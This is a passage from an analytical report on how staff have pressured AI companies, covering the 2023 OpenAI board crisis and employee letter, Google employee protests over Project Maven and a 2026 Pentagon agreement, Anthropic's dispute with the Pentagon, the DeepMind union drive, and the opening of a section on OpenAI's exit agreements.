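The staff letter appeared on Monday morning. Sutskever signed it and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. Shear, only a day or two into the job, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

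On Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Murati went back to her old job. In a message to staff published by OpenAI, Altman thanked three researchers for rejoining and wrote that the company "didn't lose a single employee".

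### The letter

The journalist Kara Swisher posted the letter when it had 505 signatures, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023) recorded employees' reports of about 650 signatures and then 730. A Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, put the count at 738 and then, by the end of Monday, at 747 of about 770 employees, or 97%. Field gives more than 750, so the final number is slightly uncertain.

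The signers wanted every director to resign, two new independent directors to join the board, and Altman and Brockman to return. They first wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, then that they would "take this step imminently" unless the board agreed. Nobody gave up a job by signing, and the wording allowed them to stay if the board refused.

Murati signed first. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and briefly replaced him, and was now demanding his return.

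### Why the board gave in

The directors did not seem to fear resignations at first. Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits". On Monday a person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that the board was ready to test whether staff would leave, but the board gave in the next day.

The letter's signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for every OpenAI employee. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back.

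The offer also changed what would happen if the staff left. Without it, they would probably have scattered among several companies, and a director who thought OpenAI was becoming dangerous might have accepted that. Microsoft's offer meant that most of them could have continued the same work under Altman, at a company with a licence to OpenAI's technology and no non-profit board above it. The directors would have kept control of OpenAI but lost oversight of most of its staff. Toner testified that the offer changed their thinking about "the best way to pursue the nonprofit mission".

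Microsoft had taken the plan seriously. Nadella testified that it had finished the legal work within 24 hours and that hiring the team could have cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported. He wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a rival. "We wanted to hang on to the band", he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. But Business Insider reported in December 2023 that many of the staff did not want to work for Microsoft. Their threat to leave may have been partly a bluff, but the directors could not have tested it without risking the whole company.

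Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer for their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. It had not yet sent the money, and the deal could collapse if Altman did not return, according to *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. Some investors were considering writing their stakes down to zero, apparently to pressure the board.

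Suppose an employee planned to sell $2 million of shares in the tender offer. The sale would probably go ahead if Altman came back, but if everyone went to Microsoft, the employee would have to hope that Microsoft replaced the money. The employee therefore had good reason to make the threat to leave but would much rather not carry it out.

The board did little to win staff over. It had discussed its case in secret for weeks and then kept most of it private. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that Altman was fired over "a breakdown in communication", not financial or safety malpractice. Nadella testified that he never got a clear explanation either.

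The insiders who knew most about the case against Altman did not present it to their colleagues. Toner said Murati was "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Meanwhile, McCauley said, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about "an evil coup". Her account was secondhand, but staff clearly heard more from Altman's side than from the board's.

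The board faced other pressures besides the letter. Investors were considering legal action, more than 100 customers had contacted Anthropic, and the chief executive the board had chosen was threatening to quit. Sutskever also changed his mind, which left only three directors defending the decision. According to the Financial Times, he did so under growing pressure from staff, so some of these other pressures came from the revolt.

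### How each signature made the next one safer

A worried employee would probably not have wanted to be the only person to sign, but could join hundreds of colleagues with little risk. The expected cost of signing is roughly

chance the letter fails × chance of losing your job if it fails × what you would lose.

Suppose that if the letter fails, the board dismisses 20 signers at random, and each loses $1 million in unvested shares. Suppose also that the letter is less likely to fail the more people sign it. The numbers here are invented.

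| Total signers | Chance the letter fails | Chance of dismissal if it fails | Expected cost of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 100% | $900,000 |
| 100 | 70% | 20% | $140,000 |
| 500 | 40% | 4% | $16,000 |
| 740 | 10% | 2.7% | $2,700 |

The first signers have to care a great deal or have good jobs waiting elsewhere. Their names make it safer for somewhat less committed colleagues to join, and those colleagues make it safer for everyone else. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this pattern in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) and showed that two groups with almost the same opinions can behave very differently. If only the first 20 signers at this company were willing to risk more than $140,000, the letter might stop at 20 names, even if hundreds of other employees agreed with it.

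Microsoft's offer helped at the beginning, which was the hardest stage. If it cut each person's possible loss from $1 million to $200,000, the expected cost for one of the first 20 signers would fall from $900,000 to $180,000, close to what one of the first 100 would have faced without the offer.

Refusing to sign became riskier as the list grew. When 500 employees had signed, about 270 had not, so nobody stood out. When 747 had signed, only about 23 had not, and Altman could easily find out who they were if he returned. Business Insider's report also described employees who felt pressure to sign. The 242 signatures added after Swisher posted the letter are therefore weaker evidence of what people believed than the first 505. Even some of the first 505 signers may have signed because their managers already had.

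### What the staff were defending

Staff presented the letter partly as a defence of OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) benefits everyone. They wrote that the way the board dismissed Altman had "undermined our mission and company". Many of them presumably meant it, but they did not know enough about the board's reasons to judge whether the dismissal served the mission. The company they threatened to join had to answer to its shareholders, so moving there made sense only for someone who thought the mission depended on keeping the team together rather than on control by a non-profit.

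Employees may also have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman. Hundreds supported him online, many with heart emojis. But many also posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which is at least as much about their colleagues as about him. Murati and Sutskever both signed despite having helped build the case against him, so signing did not necessarily mean trusting Altman.

Sutskever and Murati both later said they had acted to save the company. Sutskever testified that without his change of course "the company would be destroyed", Observer reported. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that he called it "a Hail Mary". *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Her messages from the time support her account. On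 the Monday of the crisis she asked Nadella to make a public statement to help bring the team together, and warned against losing researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

The case that staff were protecting their shares rests on timing and incentives. The tender offer was pending, and the staff who signed the letter demanded the outcome most likely to save it. Sutskever said under oath that he had not been concerned about losing his own shares. But he had one of the largest known personal stakes in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by May 2026, which gave him an obvious reason to want the company to survive, whether or not he thought about it that weekend.

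Of the four motives, the wish to save the company has the strongest evidence, but that evidence comes mainly from a few executives. This motive is also hard to separate from the others, because a collapse would have hurt the mission, Altman's position and everyone's shares at once. A junior engineer could have signed for all of these reasons or just because everyone else on the team had.

The most useful evidence would be a list of when each person signed, along with their tenure at OpenAI, their team and how much they could sell in the tender offer. If people with a lot to sell signed much earlier than colleagues on the same team with nothing to sell, that would suggest money mattered. If signatures jumped just after the board appointed Shear but before Microsoft announced its new group, that would suggest anger at the board or fear for the company mattered more than the safety of an outside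 job.

Private messages from ordinary employees would help too, as would anonymous interviews with signers and the roughly 23 people who did not sign. An interviewer could ask whether they would have signed if the tender offer had been guaranteed and the board had appointed a respected insider in Altman's place. Those who said yes would have been defending Altman himself, or objecting to how the board had treated him. Researchers would still need to check the answers against records from 2023, because people may now remember their motives as nobler than they were.

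### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the full report.

They concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. They found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had moved too quickly to inquire fully, warn important partners or let Altman answer their concerns. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not expected the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

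Sutskever's deposition supports the criticism of the process. He called it "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He later testified that they had also received poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

The conclusion about Altman's conduct is less decisive than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct does not require it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said a non-profit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive.

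WilmerHale also found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety. Murati's testimony about the safety board is consistent with this finding. She complained that Altman had misled her about a safety procedure, and a director could lose trust in him over that without thinking the model itself was dangerous.

An obvious weakness of the review was that Taylor and Summers, who supervised it, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. A finding against him would have called that agreement into question. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Outsiders could judge the review much better if OpenAI published the full report.

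### A board that could not enforce its decision

OpenAI's founders wanted a board that could put the mission ahead of profit, so investors could not vote directors out. The design did not protect the board from employees, who could leave, and in 2023 they defeated it. According to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, Altman later said that although the board could legally dismiss him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure".

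The board was legally independent of OpenAI's investors, but they also gained influence through the staff. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its offer to hire every employee made their threat to resign far stronger. Thrive could not block Altman's dismissal either, but employees knew that its purchase of their shares might depend on his return.

One defence of the staff is that they corrected a bad decision. WilmerHale's criticisms of the board and Sutskever's regrets about relying on second-hand information give this some support. But the staff didn't know most of what the investigators later learned, and their threat to leave would have worked just as well against a careful board with a strong case.

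The directors also had weak ties to the people they needed to persuade. Sutskever said McCauley came to OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. Sutskever worked there every day, yet he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal.

### What changed at OpenAI

Microsoft helped shape the new board. According to WIRED, Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors with Altman's return in mind and vetoed at least two, though Nadella described their input as suggestions. He testified that he had proposed mostly business leaders because he didn't think "the challenge was safety". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing board had formally appointed its successors.

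Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, along with three new directors whose experience was mainly in running or advising large organisations. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline could help the board learn about problems from more people than Murati and Sutskever, if employees trust it.

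In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control over those directors. Microsoft held about 27% of the shares, slightly more than the Foundation, and valued its stake at roughly $135 billion, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*.

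The restructuring left the legal power to dismiss Altman largely intact but changed the duties of the directors who would use it. In 2023, the directors' only duty was to the mission. Directors on the commercial board must now consider shareholders too, except on safety and security, where OpenAI's agreements with state officials require them to put the mission first. A director who wanted to dismiss a chief executive for lack of candour would have to decide whether that was a safety and security matter.

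### Whether a dismissal would last today

OpenAI's board could still dismiss Altman but would be less likely to try. He sits on the board, and in May 2026 D'Angelo was the only remaining director who had voted to dismiss him. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" with the board and had exceeded his expectations.

If the directors did dismiss Altman, the staff would have even more money at stake than in 2023. OpenAI's valuation, $86 billion in the 2023 tender offer, had reached $852 billion by May 2026, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. Employees expecting a stock market listing would have much the same reason to protect the share price as those who were waiting for the tender offer. Microsoft would be at least as useful a refuge, because the 2025 agreement extended its rights to OpenAI's technology. Employees also now know that a mass threat to resign can work, which makes it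 easier to persuade the first few people to sign.

Some changes since 2023 favour the board. OpenAI now has several thousand employees, so it could lose a few hundred and keep operating, and many long-serving staff have sold shares in later tender offers. It also has more investors and suppliers, and any single company would find it hard to hire all its staff. The current directors know more about running large companies and are much less likely to surprise their biggest investor.

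To give a dismissal a better chance, the board would need a successor who had agreed in advance to defend the decision to staff, and evidence from several first-hand sources that it was willing to publish. It would also help to talk to Microsoft beforehand and to wait until employees had finished any planned share sale. These steps would take time and involve more people, so Altman would be more likely to find out. Sutskever had tried to prevent that by sending his memo in a disappearing email.

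## Staff protests over military work at Google, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's employees defeated their board within days because nearly all of them threatened to leave together. Google's employees have never been that united over military work. About one in twenty signed their largest petition, and far fewer resigned. They still got Google to give up a Pentagon drone contract in 2018, but they could not stop it from signing a much broader agreement in 2026.

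### What Project Maven did

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Some of the video went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Maven's software searched the video for objects such as vehicles and buildings and labelled them for an analyst to check. The Intercept, a news site that helped to expose Google's role, reported in 2018 that the military wanted to improve its targeting of air strikes against Islamic State.

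Google described the project as a way to save lives and spare people tedious work, while critics on its staff saw it as a step towards killing people. Both could be right, because software that labels a lorry does not fire at it but does help someone decide whether to fire.

Google won the Maven work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia company that held the formal contract. This arrangement helped keep Google's part secret. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) published emails in which Google's defence sales team expected $15 million over 18 months and thought spending would eventually reach $250 million a year. The team also linked Maven to a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years. After staff found out, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told them the Maven contract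 was worth "only" $9 million.

### The protest of 2018

News of the contract spread inside Google in late February 2018 and reached the press in March. Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel it immediately and refuse all future military work. Google defended the project, and about a dozen employees resigned, according to Gizmodo, a technology news site. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the resignations in the dozens. Gizmodo's figure seems more reliable, because Gizmodo had spoken to several of the people leaving and The Intercept reported a similar number.

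More than 700 academics signed a letter demanding that Google end the contract. The letter probably worried the company more than the resignations did, because universities train the researchers it wants to hire.

On June 1, Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. She gave the backlash as the reason, according to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018), which relied on Gizmodo's reporting. Executives rarely attribute a decision to protest so openly, though the backlash also included hostile press coverage and the academics' letter.

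A dozen resignations could hardly have hurt a company of about 80,000 people. The greater danger was to Google's reputation, which some people at the company had worried about from the start. In the leaked emails, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned that the story would be "red meat to the media". Google could also give in more easily because it could let the contract expire instead of breaking it.

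### A pledge that lasted less than seven years

On June 7, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles for the company. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The petition had asked for an end to all military work, but Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue, according to BetaNews' *Google says it will continue to work with the military on AI* (2018).

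Google's exit from Maven was also only partial. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, wrote that another company would take over the image recognition work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service, so Google would still rent out computers for the project.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with its AI principles.

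Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance on February 4, 2025, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. He later told an interviewer that the principles had not changed, because the basic test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner replies that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. Turner is right that the change was large, because the old principles ruled out certain work whatever the benefits.

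Google still held back from some military work after the change. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Turner quotes a Bloomberg report that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

### Maven without Google

Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced Google as Maven's main commercial partner. Vincent (2025) reported that by May 2025 the system had more than 20,000 users, over twice as many as in January, and NATO had ordered its own version. The ceiling on Palantir's contract passed $1 billion that month. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran, ten times as many as it could have struck before. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to give Maven's main software a permanent place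 in its budget.

The protest changed who built Maven but did not stop the project. It may have delayed the work, but no published schedule shows by how much. Employees who wanted to keep their own work out of drone strikes still succeeded. Those who hoped to keep AI out of targeting altogether achieved much less, because another company was willing to do the job.

### The Project Nimbus dismissals

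Google's next major dispute over military work concerned Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021 to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Biddle writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) that the project supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. On April 16, 2024, during the war in Gaza, employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, for several hours. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in total by the organisers' count.

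Google kept the contract and said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disrupting the offices. The organisers said that some had only been nearby, and a group of the dismissed workers complained to the US National Labor Relations Board.

In 2018 Google had responded to the Maven petition by holding debates with speakers on both sides. An occupation is much more disruptive than a petition, so the dismissals don't prove that Google had become less tolerant of the same behaviour. But they made the risks of direct action obvious to the remaining employees. When Turner planned his own campaign two years later, he ruled out sit-ins and strikes because he thought Google's executives had prepared for them.

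### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the military's classified networks, and Maven's users relied on Claude for tasks such as searching documents. A July 2025 contract worth up to $200 million barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits and accept "any lawful use". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until February 27 to comply.

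The dispute was partly about how much protection the law gives. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can legally buy data about people from commercial brokers, and an AI model can combine that data into a detailed picture of someone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore still allow something many people would call mass surveillance.

Anthropic's leaders refused. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for compromised foreign firms, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors could not use Claude for anything, but he later backed down, so contractors only had to remove it from their Pentagon work.

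In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's own designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

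The decision to refuse came from Anthropic's leadership, so it is not an example of staff forcing a company to change course.

### Google's classified agreement

OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and on April 27 the press reported that Google had signed too. The Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google and the Pentagon agreed that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operations, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

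Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. The number of signatures reached about 1,000 by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. The researcher said that some colleagues didn't know about the letter or the agreement, because Google had never clearly told staff about the negotiations. In a memo, management wrote that Google "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue to do so.

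Several people left over the following months. Turner resigned over the agreement and published his account on July 15. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked on AI for electricity grids, stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

The most valuable person to leave was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He announced his departure on August 5 along with several other prominent researchers, the same day Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Dean and three colleagues were founding a company. No public evidence connects his decision to the Pentagon agreement, so counting him among the protesters would exaggerate how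 much the agreement hurt Google.

### How Alex Turner tried to stop the deal

Turner began his campaign in January 2026, after federal agents shot and killed two people during immigration operations. At first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration authorities. When the Pentagon started pressing AI companies to accept its terms, he shifted his focus to the military agreement.

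Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might care if ten hard-to-replace people did, or even one. He settled on Dean, who helped to lead Gemini, had publicly criticised the immigration authorities and had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In terms of the earlier model of a threat to leave, Turner was looking for one person whose resignation would do as much damage as a mass walkout, without the need to coordinate hundreds of people.

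Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied.

Turner then tried to show Dean that he had support. On February 26 he wrote in a DeepMind discussion channel that the industry should stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart, and he used those responses to find people who might sign a petition. About 250 employees signed it within a day or two, asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed the same limits.

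Dean's one public step was to sign a court brief in support of Anthropic in March, along with staff from other labs. The New York Times reported that the brief added to some officials' worries about relying on Google, which had already abandoned one military contract after a protest. Turner may therefore have helped to slow the negotiations, and the Maven protest was still affecting Google's relations with the Pentagon eight years later. He also sent memos urging Google's lawyers to have the company file its own brief. Microsoft filed one, but Google did not.

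Turner's managers were harder to persuade because they thought there was nothing to oppose. Throughout March, senior managers assured him that Google's leaders would never accept "all lawful use". He sent them a memo arguing that the leaders would, citing Google's large government business, its antitrust cases and its record of complying with smaller requests. He doesn't think he persuaded any of them. People who believed those assurances had no reason to threaten to resign until it was too late.

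On March 17 he had lunch with Dean and proposed a different kind of contract, which he had set out in a 25-page document. Under it, Google would require human control over each use of force and forbid the use of its AI to profile people who were not already under investigation. A seven-member panel, chosen by the chief scientist, would review military contracts. Management could overrule the panel but would have to disclose this to Google's AI employees once a year. Several senior colleagues had signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai, but Dean did not pursue the idea of leading the panel.

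Turner made his last attempt on April 1, in a direct message to Hassabis. Hassabis asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal. One of them referred Turner to junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but warned that he would not get an answer for months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but the senior staff did not reply. Google signed the agreement before anyone gave him a decision, and he learned of it from a group chat.

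His efforts outside the company also failed. Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, told a conference in Paris that the organisation he chaired would probably poll its members on supporting Anthropic, but it never did.

Turner's account is detailed, but it is one participant's version, and he chose not to reveal private conversations. Readers cannot check his central belief that Dean had the power to stop the deal and never threatened to leave over it. Turner infers this from the lack of binding limits in the contract, but Pichai may have heard such a threat and signed anyway. Dean's value to Google is better documented. Before Dean left in August, Pichai held several meetings to try to persuade him and his co-founders to stay.

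### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

The two disputes differed in almost every way that affects employee leverage.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $15 million at first; the sales team expected $250 million a year | No announced figure; Google's 2025 Pentagon AI contract had a $200 million ceiling |
| Rivals' conduct | Several companies wanted the work, but Google was the one in the news | OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms; Anthropic refused |
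| Government pressure | No known threat of punishment | The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic and set a deadline for other contractors |
| Internal communication | Large mailing lists, an internal social network and organised debates | Google had closed many lists and the network; some staff had not heard of the deal |
| Job market | Fast hiring and few layoffs | Layoffs for many engineers; very high pay for the best AI researchers |
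| Disclosure | Staff found out with about a year of the contract left | Staff had little time between the first reports and the signing |

The 2026 protest was also much smaller. Roughly 0.5% of Google's workforce signed the letter, compared with about 5% for the Maven petition. Layoffs and the loss of internal forums may have contributed to the decline, though layoffs explain less of it at DeepMind, where management has avoided cutting jobs for years.

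The simplest explanation for the different results is that Google had far more to lose by refusing in 2026. In 2018 it gave up one small contract and the hope of larger ones. In 2026 it could have lost much of its other government business if the Pentagon had treated it as it treated Anthropic. The Justice Department was also pursuing it for monopoly abuses at the time. Even a petition with 4,000 signatures might not have changed Google's decision.

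Government pressure cannot explain everything, though, because OpenAI faced the same government and improved its terms. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but it announced its own agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

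OpenAI's staff therefore won better wording, a smaller concession than giving up the contract. It is hard to know how much of this was due to staff and how much to customers. A ChatGPT user can switch to a rival in minutes, while someone angry with Google may depend on it for email, search and a phone. Google also signed two months later, after outrage had faded and most of its competitors had already agreed. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google seemed to hope people had moved on.

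If Google could have gotten terms like OpenAI's, its employees probably lost something because their protest was weaker, even though it could not have stopped the deal. Outsiders can't be sure, because neither company has published its full contract.

### The case for working with the military

A Google spokeswoman told The New York Times in April that the company was proud to support national security as part of a broad group of AI and cloud companies. She said Google remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Hassabis has argued that the world has become much more dangerous and that the survival of democratic values is no longer certain.

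A serious argument for this position is that an elected government is responsible for national defence and can reasonably object if a supplier claims a veto over lawful operations. The military benefits also appear to be large. According to CSIS, an American army unit using Maven in one series of exercises matched the performance of the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Analysts who spend less time gathering data also have more time to check whether a target is legitimate.

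The same technology also lets an army attack many more targets in a day, so people may spend less time on each. CSIS believes that Maven speeds up decisions without making them worse, but its assessment relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which sells the system. Matching an earlier team's performance does not show that fewer civilians died. When the military runs a model on classified networks, the company that made the model may never learn what it did there. Turner notes that even Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

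Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He still argues for refusing because he thinks that if Google had shown independence early enough, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Pentagon would have found it harder to punish all three. Palantir stepped in when Google left Maven, which weakens his argument. But few companies can build a frontier model, so a joint refusal would have been harder to get around in 2026 than Google's withdrawal was in 2018.

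### The DeepMind union drive

After petitions and private lobbying failed, some DeepMind employees in Britain turned to employment law. They had started organising in February 2025, when Google dropped its weapons pledge. If they succeed in unionising, they intend to demand that Google end its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. They also want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

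In early May 2026, DeepMind staff who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to ask Google to recognise the union, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). A recognised union has the right to negotiate for a defined group of employees, including non-members. Google told Nolan that there had been "no vote to unionize" (*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because the union had polled only its own members.

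Google turned down the request on May 20 but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. Muvija M (2026) reported for Reuters that British rules allowed 20 working days for the talks, with extensions if both sides agreed. The talks produced no agreement. A CWU official said management had treated them as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

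On November 12 the CWU and another union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a British employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Google would have to respect the ballot's result.

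Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. WIRED, which saw the application, reported roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, an article sympathetic to the union, puts the number at 1,200. She also gives 1,200 as the size of the whole London office, so the application probably leaves out about 200 people in other jobs. The better figure for the ballot is 1,000, though the committee can change the group if the two sides disagree about who belongs in it.

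Winning the ballot would not give staff a legal right to bargain over military contracts, because when the committee orders recognition, the law requires the employer to negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss more. It declined to bargain over these same subjects, "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

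The union would have some influence beyond those subjects because it could organise a strike. British law generally protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about employment, and a strike over Google's foreign customers might fail that test. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), the Court of Appeal stopped a union from blocking the broadcast of a football final to apartheid South Africa, because the dispute was political. Lord Denning suggested that the outcome might have been different if the union had first asked for a contractual right to refuse such work. Later judges were more sceptical of this reasoning, but it may make a strike over the DeepMind employees' demand for a right to refuse projects easier to defend than a strike to make Google cancel a contract.

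DeepMind's staff would have considerable leverage in a strike. Employees told Steinhorn that their skills are hard to replace and that management worries about losing people. Liguori pointed out that products such as Gemini need constant maintenance. After she published her employment contract, which banned her from disparaging DeepMind for life, the company began considering changes to such clauses in existing contracts too. That was a much smaller concession than cancelling a Pentagon agreement would be.

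The legal route to union recognition can be slow and may fail. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and more than a year later the Central Arbitration Committee ruled that the union was not entitled to it (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). But changes in the law have helped unions. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces.

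On December 1 the DeepMind ballot had not yet taken place, but staff expected it in the coming months. Steinhorn writes that the union will win if more people vote yes than no. The organisers hope that more than half of the staff will vote. If just over half of 1,000 eligible employees voted, about 250 yes votes could be enough to win, but Google's managers would have good reason to doubt that the other 750 employees would strike.

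## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and the cost of speaking out

Sofia Liguori spoke out even though her contract with DeepMind banned her from ever criticising the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept a similar ban and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Staff can act as a check on a lab only if they can tell someone their concerns, so terms like these can remove much of the leverage that scarce skills give them.

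### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement contained a lifelong non-disparagement term and forbade people to reveal that the term existed. OpenAI paid staff partly in profit participation units, which worked much like shares. According to its exit papers, departing staff had to sign the agreement within 60 days to keep their vested units.

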